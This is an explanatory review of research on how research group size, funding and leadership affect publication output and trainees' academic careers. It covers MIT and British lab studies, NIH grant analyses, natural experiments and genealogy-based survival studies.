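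The ranking changed when Conti and Liu looked only at what they called breakthrough papers, those in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*. Graduate students contributed as much to these as postdocs with their own fellowships. Postdocs without fellowships had no detectable effect. Technicians had a detectable effect on breakthrough papers, but not on the total number of papers. Liu has suggested that graduate students may be better able to take on long and risky projects.

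That explanation is plausible, but the data can't distinguish it from selection. Fellowship committees choose promising postdocs, who choose promising laboratories, and a PI on the way to a major result may be able to afford more technicians. Publication in three famous journals is also a narrow definition of a breakthrough and depends partly on editors' tastes.

There is also evidence against simply preferring postdocs. Times Higher Education describes a study, then under review, in which the most productive laboratories had the highest proportion of doctoral students. The groups with the highest-quality publications had more varied funding and leaders who spent more of their time on research. A PI deciding whom to hire would do better to consider the project and the applicants than to rely on any of these averages.

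### A reported turning point near 25 members

MIT's laboratories were larger than the British ones. They averaged about five postdocs, three graduate students and two technicians, and each additional member was associated with about a quarter of a paper more per year. Howie reports that the laboratories published 7,844 papers, and Conti and Liu had 1,482 yearly observations. A laboratory therefore published about 5.3 papers a year, or about 0.48 per person, counting the ten members and the PI. Marginal output was roughly half of average output, which corresponds to a scale exponent of about 0.5, close to the British estimate.

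The better-known result is that laboratories can become too large. Pipette Gazette's *How Big Is Your Lab?*, a newsletter item from a graduate school in Texas, relays Liu's account in *Science* that output rose more and more slowly as laboratories grew, and that adding people became counterproductive at 25 members. Howie gives the same number, and a turning point of 22 for breakthrough papers. However, Conti and Liu do not list a turning point among the main findings in their paper's introduction. They say there that larger laboratories publish more, and they emphasize who the members are.

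The slowdown is probably more reliable than the exact turning point. Researchers often estimate a turning point by adding a squared term to a regression. The fitted curve must eventually turn down, even if the data only level off, and the location of its peak depends heavily on a few very large laboratories. If Conti and Liu's estimate came from such a curve, it would be weak evidence that a laboratory of thirty publishes less than one of twenty-five.

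The slowdown would matter well before output peaked. If marginal output fell steadily from 0.25 papers a year per added member at ten members to zero at 25, the twentieth member would add less than a tenth of a paper a year. Growing from ten members to 25 would add about 1.9 papers a year to the 5.3 that the laboratory already published, so multiplying its membership by two and a half would increase its output by about a third.

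This conflicts with the British result, where marginal output hardly fell. Cook and colleagues had too few large groups to reliably detect a slowdown above twenty members, and MIT had more people per laboratory, so each result could be right for the group sizes it mostly covers. The results could also differ because the MIT data come from a single elite department. *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities* (2022) notes that such places may have advantages other than larger groups, such as better technical support, higher pay and more administrative staff.

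### Why older counts disagree

Some earlier researchers found that larger groups produced more per person. Wallmark and colleagues (1973), in *The increase in efficiency with size of research teams*, reported that productivity per member roughly tripled as a team grew from 1 to 50 people, and they found no best size. If that were right, a team of 50 would produce about 150 times as much as a single researcher, and funders should concentrate all researchers in a few very large groups.

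The result depends on an unusual definition of a team. Cohen (1991), in *Size, age and productivity of scientific and technical research groups*, explains that Wallmark and colleagues studied papers on the Gunn effect, a way of producing microwaves in semiconductors, and treated everyone at one institution who had written on the subject as one team. IBM's 125 authors therefore counted as one team, and the 162 at Bell Telephone Laboratories as another. Wallmark and colleagues measured output by the number of references to a team's papers from outside the team. Cohen recalculated the figures for the 18 teams with published data and found no significant relation between size and output per member, with a correlation of about 0.16. He could not check the larger sample that Wallmark and colleagues had also analysed, because they never published those data.

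Cohen distinguished two ways of defining a group. Some researchers start from a set of papers and sort their authors into groups. Others start from an institution's list of laboratories and then find each laboratory's papers. The first method leaves out anyone who published nothing, and it tends to put productive people into large groups because they have more co-authors.

Cohen illustrates the problem with Price and Beaver's study of 533 memos that biochemists circulated through an NIH information exchange in the 1960s. Price and Beaver put two scientists in the same group if a chain of shared authorship connected them, so if A had written with B, and B with C, all three belonged together. Under this definition, the largest group appeared exceptionally efficient. When Cohen removed that group, output was almost exactly proportional to size in the rest.

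Cohen counted laboratories and their publications using the annual reports of three biomedical institutions: Rockefeller University in New York, the US National Cancer Institute and Britain's National Institute for Medical Research. The 127 laboratories each had between 1 and 46 scientists. Each additional scientist was associated with about 1.1 more publications a year, regardless of the laboratory's size, and this figure did not differ significantly between institutions. When Cohen excluded book chapters, reviews and editorials from the Rockefeller data, ten more people were associated with seven more publications a year.

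If output is proportional to laboratory size, the scale exponent is 1, which contradicts the 0.57 in British biology. Cook and colleagues suggest that Cohen had too few laboratories in each institution to detect a separate contribution from the PI. Cohen also forced the fitted line through zero, which amounts to assuming that a PI contributes no more than anyone else. But a large contribution from PIs would probably have made the relation look curved, and Cohen tested for curvature and found little sign of it.

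The two studies also counted different things, which may explain more of their disagreement. Cohen included every publication by anyone in a laboratory, whereas Cook and colleagues included only those that carried the PI's name. A staff scientist who published independently would therefore add to output in Cohen's data but not in theirs. Cohen also counted only professional scientists, who are more likely to lead papers than doctoral students are. Each was associated with 5.4 publications over five years, compared with 1.9 for an additional member of a British group. Output may really grow in proportion to size in laboratories of established scientists but depend more on the PI in those made up mainly of trainees.

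Arithmetic errors have also produced apparent size effects. M. M. Qurashi concluded from the records of Pakistan's government laboratories that applied research laboratories should generally stay below 100 scientists. Cohen noticed that the records gave two-year publication totals through 1962 and annual totals from 1963, by which time the laboratories had grown. Qurashi had apparently not adjusted for this, which made the early, smaller laboratories look about twice as productive as they were. After the correction, output was proportional to size.

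The wider literature is no more consistent. Hernandez-Villafuerte, Sussex and colleagues (2017), in *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research*, reviewed 60 studies that were at least partly about biomedical research. Thirteen of them dealt with individual laboratories or research units. Three found diminishing returns to size, three found increasing returns and three found constant returns. Two found that productivity rose and then fell as size increased, one was unclear, and one gave different answers for different situations.

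This even split is weak evidence that size makes no difference. Hernandez-Villafuerte and colleagues did not weight the studies by quality, because the methods were too different to compare. A survey that defined groups arbitrarily therefore counts as much as one that used full staff lists. For example, Seglen and Aksnes found that papers per person did not vary with size among 180 Norwegian microbiology groups, but Abramo and colleagues point out that the pair had defined the groups by co-authorship.

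The optimal sizes quoted in the review also need careful reading. The review reports one study in which productivity may start to fall above 6 to 12 members, but it also lists Kenna and Berche's upper critical sizes, which do not apply to single laboratories.

### Output and grant money

Some researchers have used a laboratory's funding in place of its number of members. Funding is easier for a funder to look up, and it is what a funder can change. *Measuring the Scientific Output and Impact of NIGMS Grants* (NIGMS, 2010) is the best-known analysis. It is by Jeremy Berg, then the director of NIGMS, the part of NIH that supports basic biomedical research. Berg took 2,938 investigators who held NIGMS grants in 2006, added up their main NIH research grants for that year, and counted the papers linked to those grants from 2007 to mid-2010.

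The median investigator had $220,000 a year in direct costs and published six papers. Berg sorted the investigators into funding bands and plotted the median for each. The number of papers and the average impact factor rose with funding and peaked at around $700,000 a year. Cook and colleagues put the peak at about $750,000.

Cook and colleagues point out that Berg reported no statistical test of whether output fell beyond the peak. The range within each band was wide, and a median can drop by chance from one band to the next. Berg called the analysis preliminary and noted that it left out money from sources other than NIH. If the best-funded investigators also had the most outside money, their NIH totals understated what their papers had cost. Two months later, in *Another Look at Measuring the Scientific Output and Impact of NIGMS Grants* (NIGMS, 2010), Berg wrote that output "appeared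 to reach a plateau", a weaker claim than a peak and easier to defend.

The peak has nonetheless figured in arguments about policy. Cook and colleagues say that Berg's analysis led NIH to give additional review to grants for well-funded laboratories, but in the original post Berg presented the data as support for a policy that NIGMS had already adopted. Even a plateau would justify such a review, since a funder gains little by giving more money to a laboratory whose output has stopped rising.

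Cook and colleagues also describe a Canadian study by Fortin and Currie (2013), which found that researchers with larger grants published more papers and received more citations. The relation was weak, however, and output rose less than proportionally with funding. Doubling one researcher's grant should therefore add less output than giving the same amount to a second researcher who is about as good.

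Funding curves are at best an indirect guide to group size. A grant pays for equipment, animals and materials as well as salaries, so two laboratories with the same budget can have very different numbers of people. A laboratory that spends heavily on equipment could be on the flat part of Berg's curve with only five members, each getting as much of the PI's time as they need.

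## Moves, deaths and funding changes as tests of cause

Comparing different PIs' laboratories cannot show how much any one PI would gain by hiring more people. Researchers therefore look for events that change a group's size or funding, or remove its leader, for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of its work.

### Why size and output can rise together

A PI with good ideas publishes more, wins more grants and gets more applications from students. Group size and output are then correlated even if the members add nothing. The table shows three invented PIs over two five-year periods. The number of papers each PI publishes doesn't depend on the size of the group.

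| PI | Members, first period | Papers, first period | Members, second period | Papers, second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 16 | 7 | 16 |
| C | 8 | 22 | 10 | 22 |

A survey of these PIs in the first period would show six more papers for every three additional members, or two papers per member, close to the 1.9 that Cook and colleagues estimated for British biology. Counting the PIs, the groups have 3, 6 and 9 people, and the scale exponent would be about 0.7. Yet the whole pattern comes from differences in the leaders' ability, which inflate the estimated effect of size. Fixed effects, which compare each PI only with themselves over time, would correctly show no effect of size here, because all three PIs gained two members but published no more papers than before.

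However, fixed effects remove only lasting differences. Suppose a discovery between the two periods raised C's papers from 22 to 28 and led to the grant that paid for C's two new members. Together, the three PIs would then have gained six members and six papers. A fixed-effects estimate would be one paper per member, although the true figure is still zero. This bias is upward too, because the discovery increased both papers and group size.

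*Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026) found signs of a similar process among 26,876 leading Brazilian researchers. It used asymmetries in the statistical relation between how many papers researchers had published and how many different co-authors they had to judge which was more likely to drive the other. The data fitted productivity leading to collaboration considerably better than the reverse, and the two directions were easiest to tell apart in laboratory-based fields. This is only indirect evidence about group size, because co-authors are not the same as group members, the researchers were all already prominent, and methods of this kind depend on assumptions about the data that are hard to check.

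Trainees also choose their groups. If a student who would publish well anywhere joins a well-known PI, the PI's group looks better at producing papers than it is. The resulting estimate may still be right for that PI, who will probably keep attracting strong students. But it is too high for a funder who wants every PI to take two more students, because there are not enough strong students for every group.

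Finally, PIs get credit for papers to which they contributed little beyond money and space. If every member of a group adds the PI's name to one paper a year that they would have written in any group or alone, a PI with ten members appears twice as productive as a PI with five. This exaggerates what the PI contributes and what the PI gains from a larger group.

Random mistakes in counting members bias results in the opposite direction, as does omitting papers that members publish without the PI. If members of large groups publish without the PI more often, counts based on the PI's name understate what large groups produce.

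### Faculty who moved between universities

Sam Zhang and colleagues, in *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities*, followed 78,802 tenured and tenure-track faculty at 262 US universities from 2008 to 2017. They divided 25 disciplines into 12 where faculty usually publish with members of their own research group and 13 where they usually don't. They also separated the papers each person wrote with group members from the rest.

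Faculty in disciplines with group authorship published 1.92 papers a year, compared with 1.05 in other disciplines. The entire difference came from papers written with group members. Without those papers, the figures were 0.74 and 0.78.

A chemist without a group might publish more than 0.74 papers a year. Any paper with even one student author counts as a group paper, including papers that the professor would otherwise have written alone. A professor without students would also have more time to write. The comparison shows which papers make up the extra output, but not how many of them would go unwritten without the group members.

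Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to explain why faculty at the most prestigious universities publish about twice as much as those at the least prestigious. They ranked the universities in each discipline by prestige and divided them into ten bands. In disciplines with group authorship, the top band had on average 4.2 times as many funded graduate students and postdocs per faculty member as the bottom band. Group members were hardly more productive at more prestigious universities, with each step up in prestige associated with only 0.0075 more papers per member per year. The higher output of elite faculty therefore seemed to come from having larger groups rather than more productive members.

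That explanation is incomplete even on these figures. Papers with group members rose by 0.06 a year with each step up in prestige, but papers without them also rose, by 0.04, so a good part of the elite advantage is in papers without a student or postdoc from the group. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this second increase but cannot explain it.

Zhang and colleagues used faculty who changed jobs as a closer test of cause. In the disciplines with group authorship, 806 faculty moved in mid-career, some to departments with more funded students and postdocs per professor and others to departments with fewer. The researchers matched the two sets of movers by discipline, rank, gender, previous output, previous group size and previous department. They dropped 28 people who had no good match and compared the remaining 778. In the third and fourth years after the move, faculty who had gone to departments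 with more funded students and postdocs had 0.9 more group members, give or take 0.4, than those who had gone to departments with fewer.

The matching accounts for much of the difference in ability, but not for prospects that past papers don't reveal. A rich department may recruit a professor whose work is about to become more successful by offering several funded positions. That professor's group would probably have grown elsewhere too.

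The larger problem is that this test is evidence that available labour enlarges groups, but not that larger groups publish more. For the second step, Zhang and colleagues relied on regressions in which faculty were more productive in departments with more funded labour. More labour predicted more papers with the professor as last author, the leader's usual position, but not as first author. This would be expected if group members did the additional work, but also if strong departments attracted both strong leaders and money.

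Zhang and colleagues' measure of group size makes the second step harder to test. They had no staff lists, so they counted the non-faculty co-authors at the professor's address over three years. A student who published nothing did not count as a member, and a group whose students started publishing would appear to have grown. They argue that three years is long enough to catch 94% of the members who publish. But the count still omits members who don't publish, and these were the great majority of graduate students in Ross and colleagues' payroll records. When size is counted this way, larger groups will have more papers almost by definition.

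Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that more labour should raise output proportionally (a scale exponent of 1). Their evidence does not establish this, because it fits the exponents of about 0.5 found in British biology and at MIT equally well.

### Changes in a laboratory's funding

Payroll records include lab members whom other sources miss. Sattari, Bae and colleagues (2022), in *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output*, linked NIH grants at 72 US university campuses to everyone paid from them and to all the biomedical papers those people wrote. The data covered 10,202 laboratories, each defined as all the projects under one PI. The average laboratory had $362,198 a year in NIH funding and 9.3 people on its grants, but the time charged added up to only 1.9 full-time jobs. Many of these people worked on the grants for only part of the year or part of the week, so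 a head count is a poor guide to how much labour a PI has.

When funding rose by $100,000, about three quarters of the additional direct spending went on staff. Most of the growth in employment was among research staff and faculty rather than students and postdocs, so a better-funded laboratory differs from a small one in its mix of people as well as its size.

Sattari and colleagues related each laboratory's papers in a given year to its funding in that year, the three years before and the three years after. The later funding serves as a check, because a grant that arrives in 2015 cannot have produced a paper in 2013. If later funding predicts earlier papers, it must be following output or reflecting something else about the laboratory.

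Without fixed effects, papers were strongly related to funding that arrived after their publication and only weakly to funding that had arrived before. NIH was giving grants to PIs who already published a lot. With fixed effects for each PI, the relation between papers and later funding became weak, and an additional $100,000 led to about 0.8 more papers over the next three years. More than half of that gain came in the third year, so a study that compared a laboratory's size and output in the same year would miss most of it.

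This contrast is a reason to distrust any funding curve that compares different investigators at one time, such as the one in Berg's analysis of NIGMS grants. Such a curve reflects both the effect of funding and differences between the investigators who receive more or less of it. The resulting bias may vary along the curve, so it could change the curve's shape as well as its slope.

The estimate of 0.8 papers may still be too high. Sattari and colleagues point out that a PI with new money might hire unusually productive people, and that NIH reviewers might recognise a laboratory that is about to do well. Fixed effects would not remove either bias. However, the estimate is similar to those from studies using other methods, which found about 10 more papers per million dollars.

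The mean citation score of a laboratory's papers, measured by NIH's Relative Citation Ratio, which adjusts for field and age, was essentially flat as funding rose. Better-funded laboratories did have a more highly cited top paper, but this was equally true of papers published before the money arrived, so a simple comparison of rich and poor laboratories would have made the money look like the cause.

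### Papers without the PI

Only about 0.12 of the 0.8 additional papers per $100,000 acknowledged the PI's grant. Forgotten acknowledgements can't explain the gap, because the PI wasn't an author of most of the additional papers either.

Part of the explanation is that people keep publishing after they leave. Sattari and colleagues counted papers by anyone who had ever worked on the PI's grants. Of these, 53% of the postdocs' papers and 60% of the graduate students' appeared after the laboratory had last paid them. Other faculty on the grants, many of whom presumably led their own groups, also published more. Faculty as a whole accounted for about 0.25 of the additional papers, most of them written without the PI, though the estimates for separate occupations are imprecise.

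If this is right, counts based on the PI's name miss most of what additional funding produces. Cook and colleagues' exponent of 0.57 may therefore be too low for a group's total output, and the missing papers may account for part of the difference from Cohen, who counted every publication and found an exponent of 1.

Crediting all of these papers to the PI, however, would overstate the PI's contribution. If several laboratories had paid a paper's authors, Sattari and colleagues assigned the paper to each laboratory, so adding up the laboratories' totals would count it several times. The average laboratory had 26.8 papers a year by this method, more than the average British group published under its PI's name in five years. Many of those papers would have existed without the PI's grant, which is why an extra $100,000, a 28% increase in the average laboratory's NIH funding, raises the total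 by only about 3%. That percentage therefore understates the returns to the laboratory's own research.

The estimate of 0.8 papers also does not measure the output of one more member. It hardly changed when Sattari and colleagues controlled for the number of employees, so more money may help in ways other than hiring, such as by giving the PI more time for research and less need to write proposals. Separating these effects would require something close to random variation in the number of members, which the grants did not provide.

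### Deaths of prominent scientists

A leader's sudden death is unrelated to how well the research is going, so it can help measure what leaders contribute. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, started with 10,349 elite life scientists and identified 112 who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. They followed 5,267 of the dead scientists' co-authors on US medical-school faculties and compared them with similar co-authors of elite scientists who had not died.

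The co-authors' output, with each paper weighted by its journal's impact factor, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The fall took three or four years to become clear. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the co-authors first used up the star's last ideas, and that the loss became more serious when they had to apply for new grants.

Some of the fall came from the end of joint papers with the star, but co-authors' output also declined when Azoulay and colleagues left those papers out. A leader can therefore contribute to papers that do not carry the leader's name. Each star had about 47 co-authors in the data, so a loss of 5% to 8% per co-author adds up to roughly the output of two to four co-authors, a large contribution that a count of the star's own papers would miss.

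The loss seems to have been mainly of ideas. Co-authors who worked on subjects close to the star's lost more than those who worked on other things. Co-authors did not lose detectably more when the star, or someone the star had written with, had sat on NIH review panels. We would expect a larger loss in those cases if the main benefit had been access to grant money.

Azoulay and colleagues say explicitly that they measured effects between laboratories rather than the effects of mentoring, so the 5% to 8% is not an estimate of a PI's value to their own group. The study's staff records cover medical-school faculty, so they leave out students and postdocs who were in the star's laboratory at the time of the death unless they later became faculty. About 8% of the co-authors were former trainees, and their losses were not detectably larger than those of other co-authors, but they already had their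 own positions. A second-year student whose supervisor dies is likely to lose much more.

The stars were also far from typical PIs, with an average of 139 papers and $11 million in NIH grants. A star's death may also harm the field less than it harms the star's collaborators. After the 452 deaths studied in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2015), collaborators published much less in the star's field, while people who had never worked with the star published about 8% more there. Leaders may generate ideas for those around them while discouraging others from entering the field.

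### A sudden supply of doctoral students

A change of policy in China altered the number of mathematics students that American professors supervised. China sent almost no students to US doctoral programmes before its reforms of 1978. American universities awarded 65 mathematics doctorates to students with Chinese surnames in 1980 and 381 in 1990. Because these students tended to choose advisers of Chinese heritage, Borjas, Doran and Shen (2017), in *Ethnic Complementarities after the Opening of China*, compared 219 such advisers with 5,277 others, all of whom had published before the students arrived in large numbers.

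| Advisers | Students graduating per year, before | After | Papers per year, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese heritage | 0.17 | 0.26 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Others | 0.18 | 0.23 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

After 1989, the advisers of Chinese heritage published more relative to the other advisers. Part of the increase was in papers they wrote alone, which is useful evidence because a PI cannot get credit for a student's work on a solo paper. Other advisers in the departments that received the most Chinese students supervised fewer students and published fewer papers.

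Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether more trainees raise a leader's output, and they appear to. However, the gain in papers is too large to come from the number of students alone. Relative to other advisers, those of Chinese heritage gained about 0.04 graduating students and 0.3 papers a year, or seven or eight papers per additional student, and hardly any student adds that many to an adviser's list. The reform probably also brought these advisers stronger students, or students with whom they worked better. Borjas and colleagues cite a study of chemistry by Gaulé and Piacentini in which Chinese students were of higher quality than domestic ones.

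It also has little bearing on large groups. A mathematics doctorate took a median of about six years, so an adviser with 0.17 graduates a year had about one student at a time, and an adviser with 0.26 had about one and a half. A benefit from adding a second student is no evidence that a group would benefit from growing from ten students to twenty.

In the 2015 version of the paper, Borjas and colleagues report that the losses of other mathematics advisers "almost exactly offset" these gains, because doctoral programmes had a roughly fixed number of places. A study of only the advisers who gained students would have seemed to support larger groups everywhere. Stuen, Mobarak and Maskus (2012), in *Skilled Immigration and Innovation*, used fluctuations in doctoral enrolment to study what happens when the total number of students changes. According to Borjas and colleagues, the study found that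 more students in a department led to more publications by its professors and students combined. The two findings are compatible because adding students increases the total number of papers, while moving students between advisers mostly changes which groups produce them. But Stuen and colleagues studied whole departments, so their result does not show whether the additional students should join large or small groups.

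### Delayed grants and budget cuts

Delays in NIH grants come closer to changing the size of individual laboratories by accident. NIH's standard research grant, the R01, lasts four or five years, and the PI can then apply to renew it. The money for an approved renewal sometimes arrives late. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) covers only successful renewals, so every laboratory had passed the same review. More than 20% of the renewals between 2005 and 2018 followed a funding gap of over 30 days.

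In laboratories with only one R01, a funding gap made staff 3 percentage points more likely to have no recorded job in the US, an increase of about 40%. The increase was 6.1 points for students and postdocs, while faculty were unaffected. A gap had no effect on anyone in laboratories with more than one R01, which could pay salaries from another grant. One PI told Tham and colleagues that a technician had found another job by the time the money arrived.

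These grant delays could be used to study how losing members affects a laboratory's output, since they removed people from some laboratories and spared similar ones. Tham and colleagues instead followed the careers of the people affected. A study of the laboratories' papers would struggle to isolate the effect of losing people, because a late grant also stops purchases of materials and forces the PI to spend time looking for money. Comparing laboratories that lost people with laboratories that kept them but cut other spending would help, but PIs decide what to cut and may keep their best people.

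The US funding cuts of 2025 affected many more researchers at once. *Science under Threat?* (2026) compared papers by economists at 53 universities that announced hiring freezes, layoffs or cuts in doctoral admissions with papers by economists elsewhere in the same months. The clearest difference appeared in the three months before a university's announcement, too early for smaller groups to have caused it. Economists also depend less on research groups than biologists do. The cuts may eventually provide better evidence from laboratory sciences, but admitting fewer doctoral students takes years to affect a group's papers.

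### An experiment that would settle the question

The cleanest test would be a lottery among PIs who want to expand their groups. A funder would give the winners money for two additional trainees for five years, to be spent only on those trainees' salaries. It would hold separate draws for groups of about three, ten and twenty people. The marginal output at each size would be the difference in output between winners and losers, divided by the difference in their number of members. The division is needed because some losers would find other money and hire anyway.

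The funder would also have to prevent the best trainees from choosing the best groups. It could recruit the trainees itself and randomly assign each one to a laboratory they were willing to join. It would then count every paper by any member, with or without the PI, until several years after the trainees left. If it gave some of the same money to new PIs, it could test directly whether adding groups produces more than enlarging existing ones.

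Such an experiment would have to be large because output varies so much between groups. The table shows how many groups are needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, using Cook and colleagues' figures of 1.9 papers per additional member and a standard deviation of 18.8 papers over five years. The last two rows assume that a group's earlier output correlates at 0.8 with its later output and that the funder adjusts for the earlier output.

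| Design | Groups needed |
|---|---|
| One additional member for each winner | 3,100 |
| Two additional members for each winner | 770 |
| Two additional members, adjusting for earlier output | 280 |
| The same, testing whether members add half as much in large groups as in small ones | 4,400 |

A few hundred groups might therefore be enough to show that adding members increases the number of papers a group publishes, which few people doubt. Testing whether each new member adds fewer papers in a large group than in a small one would take thousands of groups. Such a study would be expensive, and many countries do not have that many laboratories in one field.

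A mentoring programme in AI alignment could run a small randomised trial of group size more easily than a science funder could, because it already places mentees with research leads and pays their stipends. If it had 40 leads and randomly gave half of them extra mentees, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations or more in the outcome it measured. If the same leads returned, it could detect smaller effects by repeating the draw with each new cohort and comparing each lead's results with and without extra mentees.

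## Career records of trainees from large and small groups

Because paper counts do not show what happens to trainees after they leave a group, some researchers have used academic genealogies, which are databases of who trained whom. In the largest such study, trainees from large groups were much less likely than those from small groups to go on to lead a group, but those who did were more successful.

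### Joining genealogies to publication records

*Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2022) followed 309,654 scientists in chemistry, physics and neuroscience through their training and later careers. It relied on *A dataset of mentorship in bioscience with semantic and demographic estimations*, which had already matched people in the Academic Family Tree, a website where volunteers record scientists' mentors and mentees, to the Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of papers, authors and citations. The final version of the study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. It covers 1.5 million scientists and 1.8 million mentorships, according to Slashdot's *Study Reveals Lab Size Impacts PhD Students' Academic Careers*.

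Xing and colleagues measured each mentee's group size by counting the mentee and everyone else who had the same PI and graduated up to five years earlier or later. Because this count covers about ten years, it is larger than the number of mentees in the laboratory at any one time. If everyone stays for five years, a PI with ten mentees by this measure has about five at once.

Xing and colleagues then ranked mentees who graduated in the same year by the size of their groups. They classed the groups of the top quarter as "big" and those of the bottom quarter as "small", so the cutoffs rose over the decades as groups grew.

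Xing and colleagues counted a mentee as having survived if the mentee trained at least one person within 25 years of graduating, so the comparison stops with people who graduated in 1995. Someone who published for decades without training anyone counts as a dropout, but the results were similar when they defined survival as still publishing ten years after graduation.

### Fewer survivors, but more successful ones

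In physics in 1990, 61% of mentees from small groups survived in academia, compared with 33% of those from big groups, a rate 46% lower in relative terms. These figures come from Physics World's *Early-career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave academia*, a report on the 2022 preprint. Slashdot reports similar results from the published study, with survival rates 38% to 48% lower for big groups between the 1980s and 1995. The pattern also held at institutions of different prestige, according to NERDS (2025), a Copenhagen research group where Xing was a visiting student.

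Among survivors, however, those from big groups trained more people and received more citations per year. They were also overrepresented among the most-cited scientists, though this advantage roughly halved in chemistry and physics over the decades studied. When Xing and colleagues included dropouts in the averages, mentees from small groups did better on both people trained and citations per year, except that chemists from big groups still trained more people.

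Survivorship bias would produce part of this reversal even if group size had no effect on anyone's ability. Suppose that big and small groups admit equally able mentees and that the ablest stay in academia. If the top 33% stay from big groups and the top 61% from small ones, those who stay will average 1.1 standard deviations above the typical mentee in ability for big groups and 0.6 for small ones. Big groups would then appear to train better scientists only because a larger share of their less able mentees had left. The same bias can mislead any study that follows only people who stayed in academia.

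Survivorship bias can't explain all of the advantage of big groups in chemistry and physics. Among all mentees in those fields who graduated from 1990 to 1995, including dropouts, those from big groups were more likely to train more than about five people. Losing weaker mentees can't raise that share, because they still count in the total. In neuroscience, however, mentees from small groups were slightly more likely to reach any given number of trainees, so survivorship bias could account for the whole advantage of big groups in that field.

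Even in chemistry and physics, the result may reflect the type of research more than the quality of the training. A chemist trained in a branch that needs large groups will probably run a large group too.

### Survivors per group

A survival rate is an average, so it is weak evidence of what happens when a PI takes on more mentees. The table applies the 1990 physics rates to two groups of invented sizes.

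| | Group of 3 | Group of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival rate | 61% | 33% |
| Mentees who survive | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Mentees who leave | 1.2 | 6.7 |

The PI of the larger group trains nearly twice as many future PIs, even though each mentee's chance of becoming one is much lower. The seven additional mentees add about 1.5 future PIs, a rate of 21%, lower than the average in either group. A PI who wants to train as many successors as possible would still gain from taking them, but a student choosing between the two groups would have reason to prefer the smaller one.

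If the ten mentees had instead trained in groups of three, with a survival rate of 61%, about six would have stayed in academia. But this assumes academia has posts for all of them.

### Limited posts and careers outside academia

Only about 26% of academic postdocs in the life sciences get faculty jobs, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. A whole field can have a survival rate of 61% only while it is growing quickly. If every PI trained three people per decade for thirty years and 61% of them survived, each PI would have 5.5 successors.

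A shortage of posts can also give trainees from large groups a lower survival rate than those from small groups, even if group size doesn't affect the quality of training. Suppose that theoretical and experimental physics each have 100 PIs and open 180 posts over ten years. If each theorist trains three people in that period and each experimentalist trains ten, 300 candidates will compete for the theoretical posts and 1,000 for the experimental ones, giving survival rates of 60% and 18%. This gap is wider than the one Xing and colleagues found, so a shortage of posts could in principle explain their entire result.

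Mentees of the same PI may also compete with each other directly. They often have similar expertise, and a department that has just hired one of them may not want another.

Leaving academia is not necessarily a failure, even though it lowers a group's survival rate. Large groups may have closer ties to industry and attract students who plan to work there, and a low survival rate among those students would mean that their training had worked.

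Junior scientists in large collaborations may also leave because they find it hard to show what they contributed. *The Rise of Teamwork and Career Prospects in Academic Science* (Andalón, de Fontenay and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with a US government survey that follows people with doctorates through their careers. It compared people's careers with the average number of authors per paper in their field (one of 217) when they graduated. The average rose from 1.8 authors in 1970 to 3.6 in 2004.

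For each additional author per paper in their field, graduates were 25% less likely to get a tenure-track or tenured post, 28% less likely to get tenure and 11% less likely to win federal funding as a PI. Women were about 6% more likely to leave academia, but men were not significantly more likely to. Many people therefore seem to have stayed in less secure academic jobs, such as long postdocs. Xing and colleagues would count many of them as dropouts, because people in such jobs rarely have mentees.

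Andalón and colleagues measured the size of author teams across whole fields, so their result is no reason for a student to choose a small research group. Team size also may not be the only cause of the result. They allowed for differences between seven broad areas of science, but within each area, fields with more authors per paper may also have more trainees for each post. By their own account, the estimated effect would account for more than the whole fall in tenure prospects since 1970, so either something else was improving those prospects or the estimate is too high.

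### What matching can and cannot remove

Xing and colleagues used matching to try to rule out rival explanations. They sorted mentees into bands by characteristics such as their PI's papers, citations and career stage, compared mentees from big and small groups only within the same bands, and discarded anyone without a match. Coming from a big group remained the most significant predictor of dropping out.

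Matching removes differences only in the characteristics it uses. Xing and colleagues did not match on subfield, career plans or ability before training, so they may still have compared experimentalists from big groups with theorists from small ones. They did match on the mentee's early papers and the papers the mentee wrote with the PI. If crowding reduces the number of these papers, matching on them hides some of its harm.

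Matching also cannot correct for people missing from the genealogy. Volunteers may be more likely to enter a scientist who became a PI than one who left. Suppose a PI trained ten people, three of whom became PIs. The true survival rate is 30%, but if volunteers entered only those three, the records would show a group of three with a survival rate of 100%. Such gaps would make small groups look better even if group size had no effect.

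Everyone in Xing and colleagues' comparison graduated before 2000, a period for which the records are much sparser. *The academic Great Gatsby Curve*, which used the same two databases, leaves out mentorships that ended before 2000 for this reason. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that some mentorships are missing, and say that they reduced the problem by choosing the three best-covered fields and controlling for PIs' productivity. Neither step would correct a tendency to omit people who left.

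### Attention from the PI

Xing and colleagues' explanation is that PIs with big groups have too little time for each mentee. Roberta Sinatra, one of the researchers, offers this only as a possibility in the University of Copenhagen's *Larger research groups can hamper academic survival* (2025). The study uses the number of papers that mentees wrote with their PI during training in place of data on hours of supervision, which it does not have.

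In big groups, survivors had written more papers with the PI than dropouts had, but in small groups there was no noticeable difference. According to Slashdot, the published version reports that successful scientists from big groups had typically written more papers as first author with the PI as last author. One would expect this if PIs with many mentees gave most of their time to a few, like the leader in the supervision model who helps six mentees and neglects four.

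But joint papers measure success as well as attention. A mentee whose project works will write more of them and then find it easier to get a job, however much help they had. A mentee who has decided to leave may stop writing papers. The PI may also give more time to mentees who already seem likely to succeed.

Xing and colleagues also found that mentees were less likely to survive in academia if their PI published more papers per year. This may be because busy PIs neglect their mentees, or because fields where PIs publish a lot also have many trainees for each post.

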